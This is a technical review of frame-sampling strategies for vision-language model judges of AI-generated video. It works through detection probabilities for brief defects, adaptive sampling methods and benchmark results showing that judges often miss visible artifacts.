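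Sampling software usually starts at the first frame of every clip, so the formula works only if defects occur at random times, and some don't. Shi and Shi (2026), in *Running a 20B Video Diffusion Transformer on Consumer Hardware*, made eight fashion clips with the generator MiniMax H3 and found an abrupt cut at frame 247 in five of them. If a three-frame defect always began at frame 247, a judge given every twelfth frame from frame 0 would receive frames 240 and 252 and miss the defect in every clip.

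Fixed-interval sampling can also miss the end of a clip. At 1 fps from the first frame, the last sample in a five-second, 24 fps clip is frame 96, and the remaining 23 frames never reach the judge. This is a good reason to add the last frame, as Song and colleagues do.

Shifting the starting frame between runs helps the judge catch errors that sampling skips, but rerunning it on the same frames does not. For a 24 fps video, four runs at 2 fps, each starting three frames after the previous one, cover the same frames as one run at 8 fps. However, they use about as much compute, and the judge can't compare frames from different runs.

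### Errors that show only between frames

Some errors don't make any single frame look wrong. Suppose a cup jumps 50 cm to the right from one frame to the next. In a 24 fps video, the cup would have to move at 12 meters per second to do that, so the jump looks impossible. But a judge that samples the video at 2 fps gets one frame from before the jump and one from after it, half a second apart. The cup seems to have moved at 1 meter per second, a normal speed for a cup in someone's hand.

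For a jump, the formula gives a chance of zero at any sampling rate, because a jump has no duration. The judge can detect it only by comparing two frames and working out that the object could not have moved that far in the time between them. If hands plausibly move objects at up to 2 meters per second, a jump of up to 2 meters can look like normal motion at 1 fps, and one of up to 25 cm can at 8 fps.

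Shi and Shi describe an error in which a frisbee teleports between a dog's mouth and the air. In frames taken a second apart, the dog could easily seem to be dropping or catching it.

An object that vanishes and returns is a little easier to detect. If a cup disappears for 0.4 seconds, a judge sampling at 2 fps misses the gap one time in five. Otherwise, the cup is missing from only one frame, and something blocking the view could reasonably explain its absence. At 8 fps, the cup is missing from three or four frames in a row, which makes that explanation less likely.

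Fixed-interval sampling can miss flicker even when half the frames are bad. In a 24 fps clip that alternates between bright and dark frames, sampling at 1, 2 or 4 fps takes every 24th, 12th or 6th frame. These intervals are all even, so every sampled frame has the same brightness and the clip looks steady. Sampling at 8 fps takes every third frame, which reveals the flicker but makes it look slower than it is.

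Fixed-interval sampling can also miss stutter. If a clip freezes for a quarter of a second between two samples, both sampled frames look fine, and the only trace of the freeze is slightly less movement between them.

### One bad frame among many good ones

Even when the sample includes a bad frame, that frame may barely affect the score. Suppose a judge scores each frame from 1 to 5 and averages the results. If one frame gets a 1 and the other nine get a 5, the clip scores 4.6.

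Denser sampling is more likely to catch a bad frame, but it also adds good frames that dilute the bad frame's effect on an average score. The next table shows both effects for a five-second clip at 24 fps in which three consecutive frames should score 1 and the rest 5. The last two columns give the average score over many such clips, first for a judge that averages its frame scores and then for one that uses the lowest frame score.

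| Sampling rate | Frames | Average if a bad frame is among them | Mean over many clips, averaging | Mean over many clips, worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 5 | 4.20 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 2 fps | 10 | 4.60 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 5 fps | 25 | 4.84 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 fps | 40 | 4.90 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The averaging judge's mean score over many clips is 4.9 at every sampling rate. The bad frames make up 2.5% of the clip, so on average they make up 2.5% of the sample, and the average loss is 2.5% of 4 points, or 0.1 points. At 1 fps, one clip in eight loses 0.8 points and the others lose nothing, while at 8 fps every clip loses 0.1 points. A benchmark that reports only means would show no difference between the two rates.

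Using the worst frame's score avoids the dilution. This suits the purpose of *Anti-Prompt*, where Song and colleagues point out that a single obvious error can make a video unconvincing. They have the judge note concrete observations about particular frames before it scores the clip, though they do not take a minimum over frames.

With a worst-frame rule, a single false alarm can lower a good clip's score. If a judge flagged normal frames as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did (28.5%) and its mistakes were independent, about 97% of clean ten-frame clips would get at least one false flag. The true share is probably lower, because frames from the same clip look alike and the judge will tend to judge them the same way.

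Most VLM judges process all the frames together and give the clip a single score, so neither rule describes them exactly. The weight they give one bad frame depends on their training and the question.

### Evidence that sparse sampling causes errors

Shi and Shi ran MiniMax H3 unattended on a Mac mini for 26 hours. It produced 17 clips of 15 seconds each, nine of animals and eight of fashion. One author then scored the clips from 1 to 5 without knowing the prompts. An automated pipeline extracted one frame per second, arranged the frames in contact sheets and flagged suspicious ones at full resolution. An unnamed AI model also wrote draft scores, but these did not count towards the results.

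| | Structure | Consistency over time | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 3.12 | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| AI draft score | 4.12 | 3.82 | 4.24 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.30 |

The differences were largest on the fashion clips, six of which had abrupt cuts. Shi and Shi conclude that one frame per second is enough to find suspicious frames but not to replace human scoring.

Sparse sampling may not be the only cause, or even the main one. It should do the most harm to scores for consistency over time, but the AI scores were closest to the human ones there. They differed most on visible artifacts such as smearing and illegible text, which often show up in a single frame. The AI model may be lenient, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B was in the *RewardVerse* test. The sample is also small, only one person reviewed it, and the AI model did not score it again at a higher sampling rate.

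Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of sampling more clearly, using much longer videos. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?*, they asked VLMs in what order a named character changes outfits in a TV episode, with five possible answers. Three open models got 16 evenly spaced frames per episode. The researchers then replaced these with hand-picked frames, one from each period in which the character wore a particular outfit. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this added.

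| Show | Gap between evenly spaced frames | InternVL2-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 73 s | −3.9 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| *Friends* | 92 s | +1.5 | +7.2 | +1.2 |
| *Castle* | 155 s | +20.4 | +19.3 | +9.7 |

On *Castle*, two of the three models rose from under 30% to about 50%. Al-Ratrout and colleagues explain the pattern with the same logic as the formula. Evenly spaced frames usually catch an outfit when the gap between frames is about as long as the outfit stays on screen, but they often miss it when the gap is longer.

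The hand-picked frames also make the task easier by leaving out irrelevant scenes. But they do that for all three shows, so this can't explain why accuracy rose on *Castle* and not on *The Big Bang Theory*. The shows may differ in other ways, and answering questions about a TV episode is a different task from judging a generated clip.

The results for *The Big Bang Theory* also show that better sampling cannot fix every error. Even with the right frames, the models answered only 23% to 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. When the question named a different character, the models changed their answer at most 31% of the time, so they were mostly ignoring whom the question was about.

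*VideoRewardBench* tested how the number of frames affects judges, although these judges compare two text answers about a video and do not rate the video itself. Zhang and colleagues gave six judges between 1 and 64 frames:

- LLaVA-Critic-72B, which its developers trained to judge, improved from 52% with one frame to 63% with 64. Guessing would get 50%.
- Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, improved less. On questions about safety, the accuracy of the 72B version fell by 6% as the number of frames rose from 2 to 64.
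- Skywork-VL Reward, which outputs a score directly, was erratic with few frames and steadier with more.
- MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique and then computes a score, got slightly worse at first and then hardly changed.

So extra frames help some judges and not others, perhaps because some of them handle long inputs poorly. But the test mainly shows whether judges benefit from more information about events that last several seconds, and it is weak evidence about brief defects. About 40% of the videos are longer than a minute, and for those even 64 frames is roughly 1 fps or less. At that rate a judge would still miss a three-frame defect about seven times out of eight.

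### Evidence that the sampling rate hardly matters

*KeyFrame-Compass*, however, found that scores for generated videos "vary only slightly" when fewer frames are sampled per second. The benchmark has 386 test cases, each with 3 to 12 reference images that the generator has to turn into one video. GPT-5.5 writes a checklist for each case, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the video against it. Tang and colleagues chose 8 fps to keep short-lived motion changes and defects in the input. They then repeated the scoring at 4 and 2 fps with the same videos, judge and instructions, and their conclusions stayed the same.

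The size of the changes isn't reported, so we can't tell how small they were or whether some kinds of score changed more than others. Some scores also depend only partly on the judge. For example, half of the score for whether people and objects keep their appearance comes from separate software that tracks them through the video.

Still, this is the most direct test of the three, and it suggests that 2 fps is good enough for ranking generators. The generators differ widely in video quality, with six scoring between 0.21 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some weak generators showed all the reference images at once in a nearly motionless grid, and others jumped from image to image like a slideshow. A judge can detect errors like these at almost any sampling rate.

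The averages could stay stable even if the judge missed most brief defects at 2 fps. Suppose one clip in five has a three-frame defect, and the judge deducts one point on a 1-to-5 scale if any sampled frame shows it. This lowers a generator's average by 0.2 points at 8 fps and by 0.05 at 2 fps. That 0.15-point difference could well pass as slight variation, and if all the generators have the defect equally often, their ranking stays the same. But at 2 fps, the judge scores three quarters of the defective clips a full point too high.

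Diluting brief defects in an average can hide skipped errors even more, because a judge that averages across frames gives the same mean score at any sampling rate. The mean would also stay the same if the judge overlooked brief defects in the frames it was given. Giving judges more frames did not help in *Physion-Eval* either.

The benchmark's other checks also don't show what the sampling leaves out. Tang and colleagues ran the judge five times at 8 fps, and the average scores varied by only about 0.001. But each run used the same video input, so this measures only how consistent the judge's answers are. They also found that the video quality scores agreed with people on 81% of the pairs in which people had a clear preference. Those pairs always came from two different generators, and the reported figures are all for 8 fps.

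For a reward model, comparing clips from the same generator and prompt would be more useful. A developer could score such pairs at 2 fps and again at 8 fps, which takes four times as many frames, and count how often the higher-scoring clip changes. If it changes often, people can review those pairs and decide which rate ranked them correctly. None of these studies reports such a count.

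## Choosing which frames the judge sees

Fixed-interval sampling takes frames at the same rate from uneventful parts of a clip as from parts with a visible defect, such as a deformed hand. Some recent judges use about the same number of frames but take them from parts where a defect seems more likely. The choice can depend on the scores of earlier frames, on movement, on the question, or on the judge's reasoning so far.

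### A second pass near low-scoring frames

REACT is the reward model that Wang and colleagues introduced in *Thinking with Frames*. It scores single frames from 1 to 5 for structural distortions, and the clip's score is the average. At 2 fps, a five-second clip gets ten frames. A first pass takes half of them, one per second, and the scores decide where the other half come from:

- If all the scores are high, the second pass takes the frames in between, which gives nearly the same frames as ordinary sampling at 2 fps.
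- If the scores are low, it takes frames right next to the first ones.
- If the scores are mixed, it takes two random frames close to each frame that scored below the average.

This makes sense if defects usually last a while, because the frames next to a bad frame will tend to be bad too. Wang and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of videos in which people had judged which one was less distorted. The second pass raised accuracy from 51.9% to 61.0% with ties and from 72.5% to 81.3% without them. With ties, that is about 45 more correct pairs, too many to be explained by chance. The second pass also accounts for most of REACT's lead in accuracy without ties. The next best judge, UnifiedReward, scored 70.1%, which is 2.4 points below REACT without the second pass.

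The second pass may help partly by giving bad frames more weight in the average, as well as by finding more of them. Suppose good frames score 4.5 and bad ones 2, and a defect covers two of the clip's five seconds. Ten evenly spaced frames include four bad ones and average 3.5. With two passes, two of the first five frames are bad. If the second pass takes two frames near each of those and one elsewhere, six of the ten frames are bad and the average is 3.0. A judge with evenly spaced frames might get part of the same benefit by giving its lowest scores more weight.

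If the first pass misses a brief defect, nothing directs the second pass to that part of the clip. At one frame per second, the chance of catching a three-frame defect in a 24 fps clip is 12.5%. If the rest of the clip looks fine, the second pass samples frames between the earlier ones, and the total chance rises to 25%, the same as with ordinary sampling at 2 fps. But if something else in the clip scores badly, the second pass samples there instead, and the chance stays near 12.5%. Two passes are therefore at best as good as ordinary sampling at 2 fps for finding brief, isolated defects. The improvement in the test probably comes from defects that last longer.

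REACT is also specialized. It judges frames one at a time, so it can't detect flashes or sudden disappearances, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work. On GenAI-Bench, which measures general preferences, REACT scored 58% without ties, while VideoReward scored 73%.

### Frames from peaks of movement

Software can also choose the frames before the VLM runs. DVAR, the system in *Artifact-Aware Evaluation for High-Quality Video Generation* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does this with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. It computes the flow for every frame, smooths the results and finds the three strongest peaks of movement. It then takes about three neighboring frames around each peak and adds frames from the gaps to bring the total to ten.

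Neighboring frames can reveal errors that sampling at a fixed interval misses, such as the jumping cup. The jump is likely to produce a peak in movement, in which case the judge gets the frames just before and after it.

To train and test the judge, Zhu and colleagues collected 80,000 clips from three open generators. Human raters marked which of ten artifact types each clip contained. The types are grouped into appearance, motion and camera. The judge, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gets ten frames and answers yes or no for each type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

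| How the ten frames were chosen | Appearance | Camera | Motion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.2 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Evenly spaced | 84.9 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| By relevance to the question | 83.2 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Around peaks of movement | 87.6 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| Evenly spaced, GPT-5 without training | 66.8 | 62.5 | 72.1 | 67.2 |

Choosing frames by movement instead of spacing them evenly reduced the judge's wrong answers by about a fifth. It helped most with camera and motion artifacts. With frames chosen by movement, a 3B version of the judge scored 82.7%, higher than the 7B version with evenly spaced frames.

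Training made a bigger difference than sampling. With evenly spaced frames, the trained 7B judge was already almost 13 points ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, however, and newer models may well beat it. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate judge for each way of choosing frames, so an existing judge might gain less from switching methods. Accuracy counts correct "no" answers too, so it doesn't measure how many artifacts the judge missed.

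Choosing frames by movement is least reliable in still scenes, where it can miss a brief defect. Any frame will show a defect that lasts the whole clip. But suppose a sixth finger appears for three frames on a hand that isn't moving, while the camera slowly pans. If the finger is 20 pixels wide and 60 long, it covers 1,200 of the 921,600 pixels in a 1280 × 720 frame. A pan that shifts the whole picture by one pixel per frame produces as much total movement as the finger would by moving about 770 pixels. If the software averages movement over the frame, the finger barely changes the average.

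In a clip with almost no movement, the highest peaks may be little more than noise, making the choice of frames arbitrary. That could lower the score substantially, since random frames scored 8.6 points below evenly spaced ones. Zhu and colleagues report no separate results for still clips. The gain was smallest for appearance, which includes many defects that don't involve movement, but it was still 2.7 points. Measuring movement in small regions of the frame might help with the finger, and would use no more VLM tokens.

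### Different frames for different questions

In the *WORLDJEN* benchmark, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) choose frames to suit the quality being scored. Gemini 3 Flash scores 16 qualities of each clip, with up to ten questions per quality, and the frames come in three versions. The table's last column is for a five-second clip at 24 fps.

| What the questions are about | Frames | Sampling rate |
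|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt, composition, lighting, color | 32 from the whole clip | 6.4 fps |
| Whether the scene, subject and objects stay the same | 16 from the whole clip | 3.2 fps |
| Flicker, smoothness, physics, human bodies | Every fifth frame, up to frame 60 | 4.8 fps |

The third version is meant to sample frames densely, to catch errors that show up from frame to frame. In a clip this short, however, its frames are further apart than the ones for composition. Its interval of five frames is odd, so it can still catch the every-other-frame flicker that sampling at 1, 2 or 4 fps hides.

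The larger problem is that the dense version covers only the start of the clip, about two seconds at 30 fps or two and a half at 24 fps. If a glass breaks in an impossible way in the fourth second, the judge won't see it when answering the physics questions. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that motion errors are most apparent when the action starts, before the generator has settled into consistent motion. But they also write that every extra second makes it more likely that the subject changes or the background warps. The abrupt cuts that Shi and Shi found at frame 247 were also far outside this window.

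A better argument for the short window is fairness. Veo 3.1 Fast makes eight-second clips and the other five generators in the benchmark make five-second ones, so judging only the start of each clip gives them all about the same test.

The benchmark ranked the six generators in the same order as human voters did. This is weak evidence about the frame selection, since a ranking can be correct even if the judge misses most brief errors. A weighted version of the scores predicted 62.6% of individual votes, while the annotators agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Inbasekar and colleagues ran six further experiments on their method, varying things like the judge and the number of questions, but they did not vary the frames.

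This approach also takes a lot of compute. It calls the judge separately for each quality, and the calls for one clip include roughly 360 frames in total, three times as many as a five-second clip contains.

### Judges that request more frames

*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses frames while it reasons. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compares two videos made from the same prompt, starting with four frames from each. It writes a summary of what they show and, if the answer is still uncertain, a provisional verdict with a confidence level. It can then output a command with a list of frame numbers, and the software adds those frames to its input. After a round or so, the software removes them, keeping only the written summary. Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so removing frames keeps memory use steady however many rounds there are.

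The model has to learn to use the command, and it tends to stop using it unless it is rewarded for doing so. Training therefore adds a bonus for requesting frames when fewer than 20% of the model's answers to a question include a request. *VideoZoomer* (2025), which trains a similar model to answer questions about long videos, found that tool use fell towards zero without such a bonus.

Wang and colleagues also compared VR-Thinker with judges that simply get more frames. The table shows accuracy without ties on three sets of human preferences and the time per answer on one A800 GPU.

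| Judge | Frames | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 8 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 69.5 | 0.9 |
| UnifiedReward | 32 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 69.9 | 2.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 8 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 5.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 32 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 10.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 256 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 73.1 | Out of memory |
| VR-Thinker | 8, plus requests | 82.3 | 80.5 | 75.6 | 7.6 |

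Using four times as many frames added less than one point, and with 256 frames UnifiedReward-Think got worse on two of the three sets. VR-Thinker was more accurate than the 32-frame version and took about a quarter less time. The two models were trained differently, so this comparison can't show how much VR-Thinker's frame requests contributed. In a more informative test, the researchers replaced the requested frames with random ones from the same videos. Accuracy clearly dropped, so it depends on which frames the judge sees as well as how many.

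The requests seem to help most with longer videos. On the longest tenth of VideoGen-RewardBench, VR-Thinker's accuracy was 0.9 points lower than on the full set, and UnifiedReward-Think's was 2.4 points lower. On ordinary clips, the extra accuracy takes much more time. Plain UnifiedReward with 32 frames comes within 1.6 points of VR-Thinker on VideoGen-RewardBench in less than 40% of the time.

VR-Thinker sometimes requests extra frames to look for something that isn't in the video. In one example, the prompt describes a girl walking, but the second video shows only an empty street. The model requests more frames in case she appears in one it skipped, though the better video is already obvious. It also tends to keep requesting frames when the two videos are almost identical. Wang and colleagues call this behavior "overly cautious" and suggest training the model to decide sooner.

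For near-identical pairs, that could be a mistake. If two clips differ only by a sixth finger in three frames, they will usually look identical in the first eight frames, and only a further search can show whether there is a difference to find. Even then, the judge will probably miss the finger. In a five-second clip at 24 fps, four frames spaced 1.25 seconds apart have a 10% chance of including it, and four more in the gaps raise that to 20%. Sampling at 2 fps gives 25%.

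VR-Thinker can request only whole frames. *Watch, Remember, Reason* (2026), a survey of video models, describes models that can crop part of a frame and examine it more closely. This helps with small defects such as the sixth finger. A 448 × 448 crop from the original frame keeps the finger at full size and takes about as many tokens as the whole frame shrunk down. But the crop covers only about a fifth of a 1280 × 720 frame, so the model has to know roughly where to look.

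Newer systems give a judge more tools. The agent in *WeVisForensics* (2026) tries to detect AI-generated videos by sending stretches of a video to specialist tools for appearance, physics, common sense and on-screen text. A reviewer found its choice of tools appropriate in 96 of 100 runs, but those tools could still have missed the defect. The agent in *Open Evaluation Agent* (2026) tests a generator by writing new prompts and making new clips as it learns more. This is a good way to find a generator's weaknesses, but it isn't meant for scoring existing clips.

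### Keyframe search in long videos

Researchers have tried for years to find the few frames that matter in long videos, with modest success. *Re-thinking Temporal Search for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 15,092 cases in which a model has to find the frames relevant to a question among tens of thousands. Existing search methods did poorly on it. The paper's own method, T\*, treats the search through time as a search through space and improved the results of the video models that used it.

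*TimeSearch-R* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search for frames. The model scored 69.2 out of 100 for how well its frames matched the ones people had picked, 5.5 points above the previous best, but it answered only 52% to 54% of the questions correctly. On a more general test, the method added 1.4 points on long videos and 0.5 on short ones. Generated clips last only seconds, so the gain on them may be even smaller.

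*VideoZoomer* has a better result. Its model correctly answered 64% of the questions on one long-video benchmark using 48 frames on average, while the base model got 58% with 128 evenly spaced frames. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, but search can reduce the number of frames needed when a video is long and the question names something to look for.

A judge's question usually doesn't indicate which frames to check. "A hand pours water" matches every frame of the clip with the sixth finger, and "does this video flicker?" isn't about any particular frame. Zhu and colleagues tested a keyframe method that picks frames by their relevance to the question. It scored 79.4%, slightly below the 80.0% for evenly spaced frames, although it did better on camera artifacts.

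### The cost compared with denser sampling

The simplest alternative is to sample more frames. The next table applies the formula for fixed-interval sampling to a defect that lasts three frames in a five-second clip at 24 fps. This assumes that the defect can occur anywhere in the clip and that the judge recognizes it in any sampled frame that shows it.

| Method | Frames per clip | Other costs | Chance of catching the defect |
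|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fps | 10 | None | 25% |
| 4 fps | 20 | None | 50% |
| 8 fps | 40 | None | 100% |
| REACT at 2 fps | 10 | Second pass has to wait for the first | About 12.5% to 25% |
| DVAR | 10 | Optical flow for every frame | High at a peak of movement, low elsewhere |
| *WORLDJEN*, flicker and motion questions | 12 | Separate call for each quality | 60% in the first half, 0% in the second |
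| VR-Thinker, one request | 8 | Written reasoning, extra round | About 20% |

Only sampling at 8 fps guarantees a frame that shows the defect. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, the frames cost about 37 cents per clip at that rate, four times as much as at 2 fps. That is affordable for a benchmark with a few thousand clips, but 100,000 clips in a training run would cost about $37,000. At that scale, DVAR's optical flow, which needs no VLM, starts to look attractive.

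The table doesn't cover defects that last a second or more, which sampling at 2 fps always catches. REACT's second pass and DVAR's use of movement peaks both raised accuracy on human labels without adding frames, so they are worth using for such defects. But neither was compared with sampling at a denser fixed interval, and the UnifiedReward results suggest that a judge may gain very little from the extra frames.

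## Visible defects that judges fail to notice

Judges overlook many defects in the frames they receive, and better sampling can't fix that. The chances worked out so far are based on the assumption that a judge recognizes a defect in every frame that shows it.

### Single frames

The cleanest test is REACT-Frame, a set of 2,100 single frames on which Wang and colleagues measured a recall of 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Frame sampling can't explain the missed defects because the judge is given each frame directly, and the prompt defines all eight types of distortion it should look for.

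The table shows how often each judge flagged the distorted frames and the normal ones. The last column is the difference between the two rates (Youden's J, applied to frames). The judges all date from 2024 or 2025. MagicAssessor, Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 specialize in still images, and the rest are general-purpose VLMs.

| Judge | Distorted frames flagged | Normal frames flagged | Difference |
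|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9% | 28.5% | 22.4 |
| o3 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 34.4 |
| MagicAssessor | 40.7% | 32.4% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5% | 17.1% | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 14.4% | 18.8 |
| Q-Insight | 20.4% | 9.4% | 11.0 |
| VisualQuality-R1 | 12.1% | 2.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9.9% | 3.5% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9% | 2.1% | 6.8 |

Even the best judges missed about half of the distorted frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught slightly more of them than o3, but it also flagged twice as many normal frames, so o3 was better at telling distorted frames from normal ones. The Qwen models flagged almost no frames, and the larger one did no better than the smaller one.

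MagicAssessor's result is surprising because its developers built it to find artifacts in generated images. Wang and colleagues explain that errors in generated images are sharp and well-defined, while those in video frames tend to be blurry and fragmented.

REACT-Frame has no human score for comparison, and some of its labels, such as motion blur, cover flaws that many viewers would tolerate. The rates therefore don't measure how far these judges fall short of an ordinary viewer.

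### Whole clips, compared with untrained viewers

*Physion-Eval*, from March 2026, includes a human comparison. Zhang and colleagues took 1,500 real videos of clear physical events and had five generators recreate each one from its first frame and a caption. They kept 1,121 scenes in which the generated versions had obvious glitches, then mixed real and generated clips in equal numbers.

Sixteen untrained viewers made more than 12,000 judgments, calling a clip realistic unless they noticed a clear glitch. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. Ten VLMs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also judged whether the clips looked physically realistic.

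Even the best VLMs had a much lower J than the viewers on both third-person and first-person video. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the defective third-person clips and more than 90% of the defective first-person clips.

The viewers were far from perfect on third-person video, so the VLMs fell short of a modest standard there. The first-person results are worse for the VLMs. The viewers' J ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the generator. J can't be higher than the share of defective clips that a viewer flags, so the viewers caught at least 48% to 62% of the defective clips.

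Zhang and colleagues also tested whether more frames would help. The table gives J for third-person clips from Kling 2.5 and first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast.

| Judge | Frames | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | Whole clip | 0.249 | 0.585 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 fps | 0.137 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 fps | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 10 fps | 0.081 | 0.041 |
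| GPT-5.2 | 12 per clip | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 per clip | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 per clip | 0.026 | 0.026 |

On third-person clips, Gemini 3.0 Pro got worse as the sampling rate rose from 1 to 10 fps. Changes this small and irregular may be noise, but they make a large benefit from denser sampling unlikely. The clips last four to eight seconds, so 48 frames amount to at least 6 fps, enough to include any glitch that lasts a sixth of a second.

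Extra reasoning before answering hardly helped either, raising J by at most about 0.02 for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude's thinking budget was only 2,000 tokens, so a larger one might help more, but GPT-5.2 was already on a high reasoning setting.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had almost no ability to spot glitches in third-person Veo 3.1 Fast clips of slow or gentle processes. They did somewhat better on clips of the fastest and most forceful processes, perhaps because Veo's errors are more obvious in those clips.

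### Naming the defect

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Bench*, tested 19 VLMs in May 2026 on 1,350 videos, including animation and computer graphics. The judges received frames at 5 fps and had three tasks:

- Decide whether a clip is real or AI-generated. Each real clip has a generated counterpart with similar content.
- Pick the more realistic of two generated clips with similar content.
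- Select every defect that is clearly visible in a generated clip from a list of six.

The third task is strict because an answer counts only if it includes all the correct labels and no others. Six options allow 63 answers, so a random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time. A judge that assessed each option separately with 80% accuracy would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The wrong options are also similar to the right ones.

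In *Verus-Insight* (October 2026), Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran two newer models on the same tasks and repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table combines both papers' results, in percent, though the papers average the scores slightly differently.

| Judge | Tested | Real or generated | More realistic clip | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four human experts | May | 93.6 | 86.4 | 80.3 |
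| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 74.0 | 48.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | May | 64.7 | 50.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | May | 53.5 | 50.8 | 7.3 |
| VideoVeritas | May | 68.2 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | October | 69.6 | 57.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | October | 66.8 | 62.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | October | 53.6 | 52.8 | 11.4 |
| Random guessing | | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.6 |

The scores on the third task make the gap between people and VLMs look larger than it is. If errors on the six options were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 9.8% would mean it judged each option correctly about 68% of the time, and the experts' score of 80.3% would mean they did so about 96% of the time. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the gap between the task scores.

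The second task is closest to a reward model's job, and its results are the most worrying. In May, no model did clearly better than guessing, although the experts agreed with the labels 86% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost nine points higher in October than in May, though it was not a new model, so small differences on these 250 pairs mean little. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score of 62.0% is too far above 50% to be luck, but the model would still give the worse clip the higher reward in more than a third of pairs.

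Larger models were not consistently better. In May, InternVL3.5 scored 34.5 overall with 8 billion parameters and 34.7 with 38 billion. Reasoning lowered the scores of the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL and raised the 30B version's score by less than a point.

### What newer models find

*Verus-Insight* also introduced a more detailed test, Verus-Bench, with 96 real and 96 generated clips. Annotators went through the generated ones frame by frame and marked 326 defects. The judges describe what they find in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matches their descriptions to the annotators'.

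The scoring separates misses in which the judge's answer never mentions the relevant object and property from those in which it mentions them but calls them normal. The table gives the share of defects for which the judge mentioned the relevant object and property, the share it reported as defects, and its accuracy at telling real clips from generated ones, averaged over the two groups.

| Judge, October 2026 | Right check mentioned | Defect reported | Real or generated |
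|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 32.4% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 37.1% | 29.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.4% | 26.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.0% | 14.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5.5 reported about a third of the defects. More than half never came up in its answers, and roughly another 13% came up without a matching defect report. Almost all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses were defects it never mentioned. But a model may check things it doesn't write down, so the first column probably understates what the judges looked at. The frames were sampled at about 4 fps, which may also explain some of the misses.

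Three examples in the paper show different kinds of failure. In one clip, a plank on the ground rises and turns upright by itself, while the judge checks a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn. In another, a potter's fingers merge with the clay, and VideoVeritas describes the contact between hand and clay as natural. In the third, VideoVeritas correctly reports illegible text but attributes it to editing, so it labels the clip real.

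Recognizing that a clip is AI-generated differs from finding what is wrong with it. GPT-5.5 correctly labeled 89.1% of the clips on Verus-Bench as real or generated, but only 53.6% on Artifact-Bench. This is probably because Artifact-Bench matches real and generated clips by content, while many of the real clips on Verus-Bench come from older research collections. A judge may recognize the general look of those older clips without finding a defect in the generated ones.

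*Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang et al., 2026) tested newer judges on first-person videos of everyday tasks, such as packing a toothbrush into a travel case. The paper's judge, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, splits the task into steps. For each step, it answers two series of yes-or-no questions, one on whether the action succeeded and one on whether it was physically plausible. It stops each series at the first "no".

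The judge's scores differed from human scores by an average of 19.5 points out of 100 on task completion and 29.4 points on physical plausibility. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the differences were 21.8 and 32.1 points. The errors on physics were mostly in the generators' favor. The Gemini judge gave Seedance 2.0 an average of 91 for physics and Wan 2.7 an average of 81, while people gave them 63 and 41. (The human averages cover only 25 of the 110 tasks.)

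The researchers also inserted physical errors into real recordings. The judge often caught errors visible within a frame, such as an object that duplicates or changes identity, but missed most short jumps in time. Those jumps may have been hard to detect from the sampled frames, so missing them is weaker evidence that the judge overlooks defects in the frames it receives. Irawan and colleagues think denser sampling is the most direct way to improve the judge, a more optimistic view than the *Physion-Eval* results suggest.

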